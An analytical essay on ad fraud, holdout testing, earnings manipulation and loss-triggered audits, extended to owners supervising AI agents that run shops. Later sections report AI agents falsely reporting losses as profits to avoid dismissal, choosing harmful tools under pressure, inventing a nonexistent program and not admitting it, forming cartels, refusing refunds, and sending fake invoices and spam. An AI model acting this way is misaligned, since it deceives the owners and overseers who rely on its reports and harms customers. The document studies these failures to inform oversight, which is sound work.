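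The protest also complicates the comparison, because people who deleted the app and later reinstalled it may have hidden part of a real decline. But it would be quite a coincidence if the number of returning riders so closely matched the number of missing paid installations.

Uber's precautions were reasonable by ordinary standards. It paid only when a new rider took a first trip with a real credit card, and it says that an internal team monitored the networks. But Frisch admits that Uber wasn't set up to take in the click records, which it later collected at about 200 million rows a day. Simple checks of those records, such as looking for a phone that had clicked on 10,000 ads, could find much of the fraud. Nobody at Uber had much reason to run these checks earlier. Frisch pointed out that staff who normally pay $40 for a real installation and find a source at $5 will think they are doing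 brilliantly.

### What the lawsuits recovered

Uber sued the Dentsu agency Fetch in September 2017, accusing it of knowingly using fraudulent clicks. Fetch's pay depended partly on the number of new downloads, according to Mumbrella's *Uber sues Dentsu agency over allegations of fraud and negligence*. Uber withdrew the claim that December, saying it would go to a state court instead. In January 2018, Fetch sued Uber over unpaid bills. Fetch said Uber had withdrawn its claim because it knew the claim would fail, according to The Register's *Fetch calls Uber's bluff* (2018).

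Uber had more success against the networks. In 2019 it sued five that had received a total of $70 million through Fetch. Tremor International, the parent company of one of them, Taptica, paid $1.7 million to settle. Its *Uber lawsuit settlement* (2020) stresses that no court had found wrongdoing and that the company admitted none.

The most detailed allegations concern a network called Phunware, which had sued Uber for $3 million in unpaid invoices. AdExchanger's *Inside Uber's Fraud Suit Against Phunware* describes Uber's claim that two Phunware employees investigated and found that most of the installations credited to Phunware came from click flooding. Phunware allegedly carried on and wrote scripts that inserted the names of harmless apps into its reports. An employee wrote in an October 2016 email that it was time to "spin some more BS to Uber to keep the lights on".

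The court ruled for Uber because Phunware had destroyed evidence, including records of where it had placed the ads, according to Reed Smith (2021), the law firm that represented Uber. The court therefore never tested the fraud claims at trial. Phunware's *Form 8-K* (2021), a notice to investors, says that the company and its insurers paid Uber $6 million and that both sides deny wrongdoing. With Taptica's payment, Uber recovered $7.7 million, or about 5% of one year's spending on new riders at the rate Frisch gave. Uber gained far more from the future spending it saved by finding the fraud than from the money it recovered.

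### Procter & Gamble and JPMorgan Chase

People often mention Uber alongside two other large companies that cut their online advertising in 2017 and saw little effect, but those cases are less informative than Uber's.

Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, cut digital advertising by $140 million in one quarter, while sales excluding acquisitions and currency changes rose 2%. Rodnitzky's *P&G fought online advertising, and online advertising won* quotes the finance chief, Jon Moeller, on the two reasons for the cut. He said some ads had appeared in unsuitable places and some spending was ineffective, partly because bots were viewing the ads instead of people. According to DMA's *P&G Throws Down The Digital Ad Spend Gauntlet* (2017), Moeller said the company's growth had not slowed and took this as a sign that the spending had been "largely ineffective".

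That inference is weak. HispanicAd's *Why did sales not decline after P&G's digital cuts?* estimates that the cut was only about 7% of the company's advertising for the quarter, and says the cut added nearly a percentage point to the profit margin. The $140 million was therefore a little less than 1% of sales. If each dollar of advertising had brought in a dollar of sales, sales would have grown about 3% with the ads instead of 2%. A company selling hundreds of products in many countries can't tell from one quarter's total whether the ads would have made that difference.

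The American bank JPMorgan Chase cut the number of websites it advertised on from 400,000 a month to 5,000. Like Uber, it acted after an outsider complained about where an ad had appeared. According to Quartz's *JPMorgan removed ads that accidentally ended up on Zero Hedge*, the New York Times had told the bank about an ad on a site called "Hillary 4 Prison". Chase staff then checked each of the 5,000 approved sites by hand.

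The bank's marketing chief, Kristin Lemkau, saw no decline in performance but warned that "It's only been a few days" (AdExchanger, *JPMorgan Chase Takes Brand Safety Into Its Own Hands*, 2017). Marketing Dive mentions two measures, the cost of showing the ads and their visibility. Both can stay the same whether or not the bank gains customers, so they don't show that the 395,000 other sites were worthless, let alone fraudulent. Within about six months, Chase had raised the number of approved sites to around 10,000 (Digiday, *After cutting back site list in March, JPMorgan Chase has doubled*).

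### Honest ads that changed little at eBay

Even when everyone involved is honest, an ad can get credit for customers it didn't bring in. The indi.ca post retells a story about a pizzeria that hires three teenagers to hand out coupons. One seems to bring in far more customers than the others, but turns out to be handing out the coupons in the pizzeria's waiting area.

The online marketplace eBay did something similar when it paid search engines to show an ad to people who had searched for the word "eBay". Its consultants calculated that every dollar spent this way earned $12.28. Steve Tadelis, an economist at the company, suspected that these people would have visited the site anyway. During a price dispute with Microsoft, eBay stopped buying the ads on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and the visitors clicked the free link instead.

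eBay then agreed to a larger experiment, which covered searches for ordinary words such as "shoes". It switched off its ads on Google in about a third of the United States for two to three months and left them on elsewhere. The marketing department expected sales to fall by at least 5% where the ads were off, but they barely changed. By Tadelis's calculation, eBay lost about 63 cents of every dollar it spent on search ads.

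Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) published the experiments in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. They found that the true returns were a fraction of the usual estimates, and that ads on searches for eBay's name had no measurable short-term benefit. The other ads influenced people who were new to eBay or seldom used it. But most of the cost came from regular customers who would have bought anyway, which made the average return negative.

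Real people clicked on the ads eBay bought from Google and Bing. eBay lost money because it paid for the wrong customers and its method of measurement gave the ads too much credit. In Uber's case, the ad networks allegedly invented the clicks.

Switching off the ads doesn't show whether the networks lied or the ads just didn't work, because in both cases the customers previously credited to the ads still arrive and are counted as organic. At Uber, the evidence of fraud came from the click records and the false app names. If the networks lied, the owner may be able to recover money and should stop dealing with them, whereas an honest search engine owes no refund for ads that didn't work.

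### How a holdout test works, and what it costs

eBay's experiment was a holdout test, in which a business switches off an activity for a randomly chosen group and compares the results with those of everyone else. For advertising, the group can be a set of towns or regions.

Suppose the advertiser from the earlier example randomly splits the country into two halves and stops its ads in one of them for a month. In the half with ads, 3,500 people install the app, and the measurement firm credits 2,000 of them to the ads. In the half without ads, 3,000 people install it. The ads therefore brought in 500 extra customers for $20,000, or $40 each.

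The ordinary report couldn't produce this figure because it sorts customers by whether a click came before the installation, and fraudulent networks control the clicks. The holdout test ignores clicks and counts all new customers in each half. If the advertiser counts only paying customers, a network can improve its result only by bringing in more of them.

Random choice also protects against the problem in the Procter & Gamble figures. A holiday, a protest or a new product should affect both halves about equally, while comparing this quarter with the last mixes the effects of such events with the effect of the ads.

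The cost of the test depends on how well the advertising works, which the owner doesn't know beforehand. In the example, switching off half the ads for a month saves $20,000 and loses 500 customers worth $25 each, or $12,500, for a net gain of $7,500. If the ads had really brought in all 4,000 customers the report credited to them, the same test would lose 2,000 customers, worth $50,000, for a net cost of $30,000. Switching off the ads in only a tenth of the country would reduce that cost to $6,000, but the smaller group would give a less precise result.

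This test is harder for small businesses. If installations vary only by chance, the difference between the two halves typically shifts by about 80 from month to month, so a gap of 500 is unmistakable. An advertiser with a hundredth of the customers would compare about 35 installations with 30, and chance alone typically shifts that difference by about 8. The advertiser would need to run the test for about ten months before the expected gap reached twice the typical chance variation. Real regions also differ in weather and competition, so the test would take even longer.

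A short test in which some ads are switched off can miss slow effects, such as a customer remembering the brand a year later. The test also requires the owner to give up advertising that appears to be working, which is hard to justify to a marketing department that has just beaten its targets. Uber, Chase and eBay all began switching off ads because of a complaint or dispute about something else.

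### Viewers that did not exist

Uber paid only for riders who had taken a trip, which did protect it against a cruder fraud in which nobody sees the ad. The best-documented case is Methbot, which Aleksandr Zhukov ran from September 2014 to December 2016 through a supposed advertising network called Media Methane. Other networks paid Media Methane to place ads, mostly videos, on websites. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*, Zhukov instead rented more than 2,000 servers in data centres and programmed them to load the ads on blank pages.

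The servers falsely identified these pages as belonging to more than 6,000 publishers, including the New York Times. The programs simulated mouse movements, stopped some videos halfway and appeared to be logged in to Facebook. Zhukov also leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them so that the viewers seemed to be in American homes. An advertiser who measured views would have thought the campaign was succeeding. Measuring sales might have revealed that the ads sold nothing, but the advertiser would probably have blamed the ads themselves.

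In 2021 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced Zhukov to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $3.8 million. The government said victims paid more than $7 million. MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* also reports that the scheme sold $3 million to $5 million in ads a day. At that rate, it would have taken in $7 million in under three days. The total from the criminal case is safer to use and averages about $250,000 a month.

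Advertisers pay verification firms to keep their ads away from bots. In March 2025 Adalytics, a company that studies online advertising, reported that these services had missed even bots that openly identified themselves. It found US Navy ads on servers running such bots, although the ads' code referred to a bot-avoidance service from the verification firm DoubleVerify. Adalytics examined over 1,000 terabytes of web traffic from 2019 to 2025, and some of the brands it found had spent millions of dollars a year on avoiding bots, according to MediaCat's *Bots are getting through, claims Adalytics report*.

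DoubleVerify calls the report inaccurate and says it misrepresents how verification firms handle bot traffic. Advertisers aren't necessarily charged for ads served to bots, so the finding doesn't by itself show how much money they lost. The bots were also not fraudulent. One type belongs to HTTP Archive, which collects copies of web pages. Still, AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics* describes records from a DoubleVerify customer in which the bot's own label was plainly visible. A filter that lets a labeled bot through may well miss a disguised one like Methbot.

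This makes the industry's own low figures for fraud hard to interpret. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA, 2026) found that invalid traffic, which includes bots, accounted for 0.1% of automated ad spending in the second quarter of 2026. Only 45.1% of the spending bought ads that someone could see on an acceptable site, but most of the rest went on transaction costs and ads that never came into view. The ANA's figures come from advertisers who joined a programme to examine their own spending and are probably more careful than average. The 0.1% also leaves out any bots that the detection tools missed.

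### When software buys the ads

Automated systems already buy most of the advertising described here, in auctions that take a fraction of a second. The clearest recent evidence that these systems can favour worthless places to advertise comes from TAG (2026), a study for the ANA and the Trustworthy Accountability Group, an industry body. The study looked for "AI slop", meaning pages that AI mass-produces to earn advertising money, with little or no human input or value to readers. These pages received between 1.3% and 2.4% of the open-web spending it examined.

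| | AI slop | Clean sites |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid traffic | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Ads that came into view | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| Price per thousand qualifying views | $7.08 | $6.15 |
| Sites built from a template | 30.0% | 1.2% |

Buyers paid about 15% more for ad space on slop sites, which TAG attributes to the sites' high scores. An advertiser who investigated only sites with poor scores would miss them. TAG suggests treating very good scores on a site built from a template as a warning sign. Real people may visit these pages, so slop isn't necessarily fraud. Its average share of spending is modest, but the share for individual advertisers ranged from 0.11% to 13.84%.

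There is little evidence about AI agents that plan and buy whole campaigns. Some companies have started using them, including the toothbrush brand Philips Sonicare, which has bought streaming television ads with Amazon's Ads Agent. But neither TAG's study nor the ANA's figures separate purchases by AI agents from those by older automated systems, so they can't show whether the agents are easier or harder to fool. An agent that has the click records and instructions to check them could be better than a busy employee at noticing that an app has more clicks than users.

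An agent that has only the usual report and is told to lower the cost per installation could easily make things worse. Suppose the advertiser's $40,000 is divided equally between two networks. The honest one charges $20 per installation and causes all the installations it charges for, while the fraudulent one charges $10 and causes one in four. Together they get credit for 3,000 installations at an average of $13.33, but the ads caused only 1,500 of them. Because the fraudulent network charges half as much, the agent moves the whole budget there. The reported cost per installation falls to $10, but the cost per installation the ads caused rises from about $27 to $40. Total installations drop from 7,500 to 7,000, a decline of under 7% that the owner could easily attribute to the time of year.

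## What a loss-triggered review rewards and discourages

The calculations for the shop assumed that its agent behaves the same way whether or not the owner is likely to check. Research on company accounts suggests that people may not. Managers can often choose which month or year a cost falls in, and some who know which profit figure brings trouble will use that freedom to keep profits above it.

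### Bonus plans and missing small losses

In *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, Healy (1985) examined the bonus plans of 94 large American companies between 1930 and 1980. A typical plan paid managers nothing if profit fell below a lower limit and a share of any profit above it. Some plans also stopped increasing the bonus once profit reached an upper limit. Healy compared these limits with the companies' accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from accounting entries, such as an estimate of how many customers will never pay, rather than from cash.

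Managers gain by reporting more profit when it falls between the limits. When profit is outside them, reporting more earns managers nothing that year, so they do better to save it for a year when it will count. Among companies with both limits, accruals lowered profit in about 90% of the years outside the limits, compared with 54% of the years between them.

An audit trigger works like the lower limit. Suppose the shop is heading for a monthly profit of £7,300, and any profit below £7,440 triggers an audit. A manager can avoid the audit by moving a £200 cost into next month's accounts, which raises this month's profit to £7,500. If the shop is heading for £5,000 instead, an audit is certain, so the manager has a reason to book £1,000 of next month's costs early and make a second audit less likely.

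Healy's evidence is weakest at the lower limit. Accruals are part of profit, so a year with very low profit will tend to have low accruals even if nobody has manipulated anything. Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan (1995) used better data on managers' bonuses and confirmed the pattern at the upper limit but not at the lower one. They suspected that Healy's method had produced the lower-limit pattern. Gaver, Gaver and Austin (1995) found that managers below the lower limit tended to raise reported profit, as they would if they only wanted to keep profit steady from year to year.

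In *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) studied how many companies reported small profits and how many reported small losses. They took the annual profits of American companies from 1976 to 1994, divided each by the company's stock market value at the start of the year, and sorted the results into narrow bands. If nobody manipulated profit, the number of companies in each band should be about the average of the numbers in the two bands beside it. They found fewer companies than expected just below zero and more than expected just above it. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies facing a small loss manipulated their results to report a profit.

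Durtschi and Easton (2005) objected that dividing earnings by market value can create the gap by itself, because investors value loss-making companies less. Suppose one company earns a cent per share and its shares cost $10, while another loses a cent per share and its shares cost $2. The first company's ratio is 0.1% and the second's is -0.5%, although the profit and loss are the same size. Small losses therefore spread over a wider range, which leaves few companies just below zero. They found no such gap in earnings per share before dividing by market value.

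Their objection probably doesn't explain everything. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015) found that the gap disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made American executives personally certify their accounts but didn't change the arithmetic of dividing by market value. Some companies probably did manage their earnings to avoid reporting small losses, but the 30% to 44% estimate is too uncertain to apply to a shop.

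AI agents sometimes invent a financial result instead of calculating it. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes an experiment in which four models, from the Gemini, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families, acted as a company's financial manager. Each model could read the company's financial data, calculate the year's result and report it to the board. Its instructions warned that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal, and the researchers informed it that its work might not be fully monitored. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. All four models reported the profitable years correctly, so they could do the job, but all four sometimes reported a false profit in the years with losses.

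The threat of dismissal applied in all five years, so comparing the years doesn't show how often the models would have lied without it. Still, the experiment resembles the shop more than the accounting studies do, because the agent itself reports the figure it is judged on.

### Barings' star trader

The British bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 because of a trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, who had been hiding losses in an account numbered 88888. The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision compared what he reported with what he had really made in its 1995 report on the collapse:

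| Period | Reported profit | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 1992 | £1.2 million | −£2 million |
| 1993 | £8.8 million | −£21 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | −£185 million |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | −£619 million |

Barings would not have sent an auditor to Singapore if it had waited for reported profit to fall below any reasonable threshold. The bank planned to pay Leeson a bonus of £450,000 for 1994.

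Internal auditors visited in the summer of 1994, while Leeson was reporting false profits, and warned that he controlled both the trading and the office that recorded it. Managers in London were reluctant to upset an operation that seemed so profitable, and he still controlled both when the bank failed. The inspection came close to finding the problem, but the apparently good results made its warning easy to neglect.

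Leeson's losses also required cash. London sent Singapore hundreds of millions of pounds, which was odd for a business reporting profits at little risk. A shop owner can make the same check by comparing the profit the agent reports with the bank balance. One famous collapse can't show how often traders hide losses, but it does show that a loss trigger is useless if the person or agent being monitored also reports the figure that sets it off.

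### Agents under financial pressure

Leeson kept increasing his bets to win back what he had lost. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) ask in *Claude Coke* whether AI agents do something similar when a business they run starts losing money. Their position paper, which argues for a view as well as reporting results, appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

In the first of three phases, AI agents ran businesses in a simulated supply chain, where ordinary coordination failures often led to bankruptcy. The researchers then studied which tools agents chose to make the money back when the options included harmful ones, such as activity on the dark web. Finally, they tested how readily agents using a web browser would complete a simulated purchase when the page hid its illegal context. The experiments had 58 runs with about 53,000 decisions in total, and in December 2026 the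 team repeated them with 16 newer models. Two of those were "abliterated", or altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests.

Hollbeck and colleagues conclude that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses and how often it chooses them. The researchers gave the agent access to harmful tools, however, and an ordinary shop's agent may have nothing comparable, so the finding may not carry over. Decisions within a run depend on one another, so the 58 runs are a better guide to the amount of evidence than the 53,000 decisions. The separate phases make each step from a failing business to an illegal purchase plausible, but the whole sequence is less certain than any one step.

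In PropensityBench, a larger test covering 12 models and 5,874 scenarios, pressure also increased harmful choices. Models chose harmful tools about 19% of the time without added pressure and about 47% with it, according to EconoTimes' *PropensityBench Finds Pressure Raises Harmful AI Tool Choices*. The pressure included deadlines and threats to the agent's autonomy as well as financial risk, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of losses alone.

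Losses may matter less than what the agent has been told about them. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents competed for points in a simulated market by choosing memes, some of them harmful. Telling the agents that their survival was at stake led to more harmful choices immediately, before they had lost anything, and they did not drift further towards harm as losses accumulated. They made these choices even though harmful memes earned less on average than the alternatives and their instructions included a warning that moderators might remove such memes.

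The agents also mentioned the problem less often under market pressure. Models called 81 of 92 memes harmful when they judged them outside the market, but acknowledged harm in only 49 of the same memes when under pressure in it.

*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) suggests that a trading agent may be more willing to take part in misconduct after gains than after losses. It altered the agent's internal activity to imitate states such as loss, blame, gain and credit, then had another trader ask the agent to help trigger a client's order. Imitated loss or blame made the agent more vigilant, and in one reply it stopped trading and said it would report the request to the authorities. Imitated gain and credit made it go along more often. However, in one of the printed replies the agent cited the day's losses as a reason to comply, and the strongest versions of gain and credit made it stop trading.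 An artificial state may also differ from an agent's response to a real loss.

There is fairly good evidence, at least from simulations, that threats can worsen an agent's conduct, but the evidence about losses themselves is mixed. An owner therefore has reason to expect trouble in profitable months too if the agent has a standing instruction that a loss means replacement. The agent is under that threat every month, but its conduct is reviewed only after a loss.

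Removing the threat may help prevent misconduct. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents ran competing coffee roasters with instructions to maximise net income and no specific target. The researchers saw no misconduct, and no agent messaged its rival. But the vending agents in Soltes and Jung's experiment refused refunds and formed a cartel under a similar plain instruction, so removing the threat does not guarantee good conduct.

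### What the operators of real shops changed

In 2025 an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent lost money, mostly by being too nice. Anthropic reports that it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they made up nearly all its customers. After an employee questioned this, it said it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

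Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs responded by rebuilding the agent. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that they gave it newer models, software for tracking customers, a display of what each item had cost, and a procedure that made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. They also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and Anthropic credits the procedure much more than the chief executive.

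Seymour Cash cut discounts by about 80%, as it was supposed to, and the shop gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Cash also approved lenient treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused it. An owner who measured only discounts would have considered this a success.

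Legal mistakes continued while results improved, and people caught two of them for reasons unrelated to profit. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign, but another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. The shopkeeping agent also tried to hire a customer as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, until someone told it that it had no authority to hire anyone.

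Losses prompted changes to these shops, but their operators also watched them closely at other times, so the shops are not pure examples of loss-triggered review. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of several companies. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says staff could monitor almost every customer interaction by hand. Other AI models checked for clear misconduct as it happened, and another periodically searched the full records.

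Andon Labs' café in Stockholm followed a similar course. Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, opened it in April 2026 with a budget of $21,000 and human staff to serve the coffee. Futurism, citing the Associated Press, reports that within weeks Mona had spent over $16,000 and made only $5,700 in sales. Its purchases included thousands of rubber gloves. The café lost about $6,000 in two months, and Andon Labs then changed the model.

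That did not solve the problem. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. Perhaps no model could make money from ten customers a day.

Both businesses suggest that operators change an agent when it loses money, but they're weak evidence about ordinary owners. Anthropic and Andon Labs wanted to see how newer models would do, and might well have replaced the old ones even after a good year.

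### Keeping the agents that earn

An owner who replaces unprofitable agents may end up with dishonest ones, even if no person or machine intends it. Suppose many owners run shops like the one in the example. At the start, 80% of the agents are honest and average £10,000 a month in profit, 10% commit misconduct that adds £2,000 a month, and 10% commit misconduct that costs £2,000 a month. Owners replace any agent whose monthly profit falls below £7,440 with one drawn at random from the same mixture.

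| Type of agent | Share at the start | Average time before replacement | Share after a year | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 10 months | 78% | 47% |
| Misconduct adds £2,000 | 10% | 88 months | 20% | 52% |
| Misconduct costs £2,000 | 10% | 2.6 months | 2% | 2% |

In the long run, the share of shops run by each type of agent is proportional to that type's share of the supply multiplied by how long its agents last. The agents that cheat profitably last nearly nine times as long as the honest ones, so they eventually run about half the shops despite being only a tenth of the supply. The owners have almost eliminated careless refunds and may reasonably feel that their method works.

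The process may never reach its long-run outcome, because AI companies release new models every few months and owners switch for other reasons. The doubling within a year is therefore the more relevant figure. If misconduct barely changes profit, as with the refused refunds in the vending simulations, replacement neither favours nor removes it.

An honest agent that earns an extra £2,000 by bargaining well would also last 88 months, since the rule gives no way to tell it from the cheat. Whether replacement spreads dishonesty therefore depends on which agents in the pool earn most. An owner who always bought the current leader on Vending-Bench would have moved from Claude Opus 5, which was dishonest, to GPT-6 Astra, which was honest.

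Some misconduct also earns nothing. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. One of them, built on Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it had not done. Another harvested about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The seven agents made no revenue in 72 hours, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices.

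When every agent loses money, the one with the best result may be the one that did least. Andon Labs had AI agents start real businesses at the end of November 2026. One business made four sales and lost $177, while another sold nothing and lost $18. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished first among the three models tested, with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business. An owner who kept the agents with the smallest losses after such a short period would be selecting for caution or idleness, and might discard an agent that was spending money to find customers.

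Training can make the same selection much faster, because a developer can reward or discourage thousands of small variations in behaviour without waiting for any shop to fail. After the office shop's losses, Anthropic suggested that developers might eventually train models by rewarding sound business decisions. If those rewards depended on profit alone, training would strengthen any behaviour that raised profit, including dishonest behaviour. El and Zou's experiment, in which models trained to please simulated customers sold slightly more and deceived them considerably more, is the best evidence that this can happen. Nobody appears to have followed a large group of owners long enough to see whether replacing agents has the same effect.

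### Whether an audit deters an AI agent

A shop assistant who cheats customers risks losing a job and a wage, but an AI agent earns no wage, and the model behind it may keep running other people's shops after one owner stops using it. An audit can influence the agent only through its instructions, its training or the threat of replacement.

An owner can write the threat into the instructions. Suppose the owner tells the agent to maximise profit, but adds that a penalty will count against that profit if an audit finds any refused refund. Refusing refunds gains £2,000 a month. If the owner audits one month in ten at random and every audit finds the refusals, a penalty above £20,000 makes refusing lose money on average. Under the loss trigger, the owner audits only 1.1% of the months with refusals, so the penalty would have to be nearly £180,000, or about a year and a half of the shop's profit.

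The problem is worse if the agent is trying to avoid the audit, perhaps because its instructions say an audit may lead to its replacement. Refusing refunds makes an audit less likely, so the agent has another reason to refuse them.

The threat of an audit can deter misconduct only if the agent has access to the rule when it decides, which is not certain if it starts each session with only its own notes. The agent must also expect misconduct to make a damaging audit more likely, and the damage must affect something that its instructions or training lead it to pursue. A loss trigger can meet these conditions for careless refunds. It does not deter misconduct that raises profit, because even an agent that fully understands the rule has no reason to expect such misconduct to make an audit more likely.

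Some evidence suggests that agents respond to warnings, but not always in the way an owner would want. In 2025 an agent based on GPT-5 told Andon Labs staff that it filled Amazon shopping carts with a special program, which did not exist. When an employee doubted this, the agent supplied a name and a list of inputs for the program. The employee then threatened the agent with replacement, intense monitoring or shutdown. It promised to stop using the program but did not admit that it had made the program up.

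Feedback can also change an agent's language more than its judgement. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports that feedback with no real content could make trading agents sound more aware of risk, while false audit findings could make them needlessly cautious. If an owner audits an agent after a bad month caused by the weather and then warns it to be careful, the warning could have either effect.

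Changing an agent's objective may affect its behaviour more than adding an occasional warning. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested ordinary business instructions, such as maximising profitability, in situations where profit conflicted with safety, and found that they led models to suppress inconvenient information. An equally forceful instruction to pursue safety produced no comparable shift, so the cause was the content of the instruction rather than its forcefulness.

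Audit findings could change an agent's behaviour through training if the owner passed them to the developer, although most small owners have no say in how a developer trains its models. The findings would also be heavily skewed towards misconduct that lost money, such as careless refunds, so a model trained on them would learn almost nothing about unlawful refusals.

Replacement removes an agent that an audit has caught, but it deters the next agent only if that agent knows it could be replaced and acts to avoid it. The agents in *Survive at All Costs* knew about this threat, and they sometimes acted to avoid it by telling the board that a loss was a profit.

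## How human supervisors behave under management by exception

The threat of an audit is of little use unless the owner audits well, which means stepping in at a useful moment and judging records they have never seen. Psychologists and engineers have studied people in similar positions for decades, mostly managers with human staff and operators of automated machinery.

### Leaders who wait for trouble

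The American psychologist Bernard Bass included both forms of management by exception, active (watching for departures) and passive (waiting for trouble), in a theory of leadership. Researchers usually compare them with two other styles. Under contingent reward, the leader makes clear what staff have to do and rewards them for doing it. A laissez-faire leader is effectively absent and avoids acting even after a problem has arrived.

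Researchers measure these styles mostly with questionnaires. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) combined 46 individual studies with 13 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Most of the correlations in the table come from one of those meta-analyses, by Judge and Piccolo (2004). A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together perfectly, 0 means they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 means one falls as the other rises.

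| Style | Leader's effectiveness | Group performance | Staff's job satisfaction | Satisfaction with the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent reward | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Active management by exception | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Passive management by exception | −0.19 | −0.18 | −0.31 | −0.14 |
| Absent (laissez-faire) | −0.54 | no figure | −0.28 | −0.58 |

Leaders who wait for trouble do slightly worse on every measure. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.18 means that 44% of groups whose leaders are in the more passive half perform above the median, compared with 56% of the other groups. Some of the evidence is thin. The passive figure for group performance comes from five studies, and the one for job satisfaction comes from three studies with 414 people in total.

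The advantage of the active form is less secure than the table suggests. When DeRue and colleagues put leaders' personal traits and all the styles into one statistical model, active management by exception had a slightly negative relationship with effectiveness (−0.13), while absence still had a strong negative one (−0.47). Leaders who score high on active supervision tend to score low on absence, so perhaps they seem effective mainly because they are present.

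None of this shows that waiting causes poor results. A team in trouble gives its leader more chances to step in late, so bad results may lead to the passive rating rather than the reverse. Staff who dislike a manager may also rate that manager poorly on everything. Hansbrough, Lord and Schyns (2015) warn that people rating leaders are prone to report behaviour that seems familiar but did not happen. Contingent reward correlates about twice as strongly with the leader's effectiveness as with the group's performance, as one would expect if general liking for the leader affects the ratings.

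An owner of an AI agent can also ignore part of the harm that passive managers do. Some of that harm could come from neglected employees losing heart, which probably doesn't happen to an AI agent.

### Where the standard is clear

The best evidence for management by exception comes from workplace safety, where the rules are often explicit. *Safety leadership* (Clarke, 2013) pooled earlier studies and found that active transactional leadership, which includes active management by exception, was important in getting staff to comply with rules. A more inspirational style did more to get them to take part in safety efforts, and combining the two seemed to work best. A later meta-analysis by Moon similarly linked the active transactional style more closely than the inspirational one to safety climate, meaning how seriously staff think their workplace takes safety, although the difference was not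 statistically significant.

*Components of Transformational and Transactional Leadership*, a 2023 study of university instructors, found a correlation between students' grades and how actively their instructors corrected problems before they grew. In teaching, the supervisor can use course requirements, like safety rules, to recognize a departure.

All of these results concern supervisors who watch. I'd be hard to find comparable support for those who wait.

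Haskayne School of Business (2022), describing a meta-analysis of 175 articles covering 104,364 employees, lists passive and destructive leadership as the two negative styles. This is the researchers' classification, not a measurement of harm.

A supervisor who manages by exception needs to know what an exception is. Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, complained that very little had been written about this and proposed that an exception is a significant change with an identifiable cause. An owner can check a standard such as "Refund faulty goods when the law requires it" message by message. Monthly profit is a poor substitute, because the owner can learn from a low figure at most that something changed, and still has to find the cause.

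### Too early or too late

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed letting pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Air traffic controllers would step in only when something went wrong. Before anyone had built this system, Dekker and Woods (1999) explored what the controllers' job would be like in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. They briefed four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher on the proposed rules, then gave them incidents to resolve using airspace maps and still pictures of a radar screen.

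In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio near two crossing streams of traffic, just after its pilot reported starting to climb. Nobody could tell how high it was or where it would land. One controller wanted to take charge of all incoming aircraft at once, but others objected that this would be "a mad scramble". Taking charge of only the nearest few might push them towards aircraft that were still choosing their own paths. If every pilot announced every manoeuvre, the controllers would get more messages than they could handle. Eventually one of them asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" The group agreed on none of the options and in effect left the pilots to sort it out.

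Dekker and Woods concluded that the controllers were in a double bind. If they step in early, they have little evidence to justify it and must restrict many aircraft because they don't yet know which ones matter. If they wait until they know, they must take detailed control of a worsening situation with little time left. Dekker and Woods argue that training and experience cannot remove this dilemma. The study had only six participants, who worked without a time limit, so it can't show how often real controllers would fail, but the reasoning isn't specific to aircraft.

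The shop's figures give a rough estimate of the cost of waiting. A standard deviation of £2,000 a month is about £365 a day, if days vary independently. Suppose a fault in the agent costs £100 a day. After 13 days the shop has lost about £1,300, which is one standard deviation for that period, and an agent without the fault would do at least that badly about 16% of the time. If the owner waits until the shortfall reaches two standard deviations, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 2%, but this takes 53 days and costs £5,300. A shop seldom faces disaster within minutes, so its owner can wait longer than a controller can. But while the owner waits, the agent may sign supply contracts and make promises to customers that the owner has to honour.

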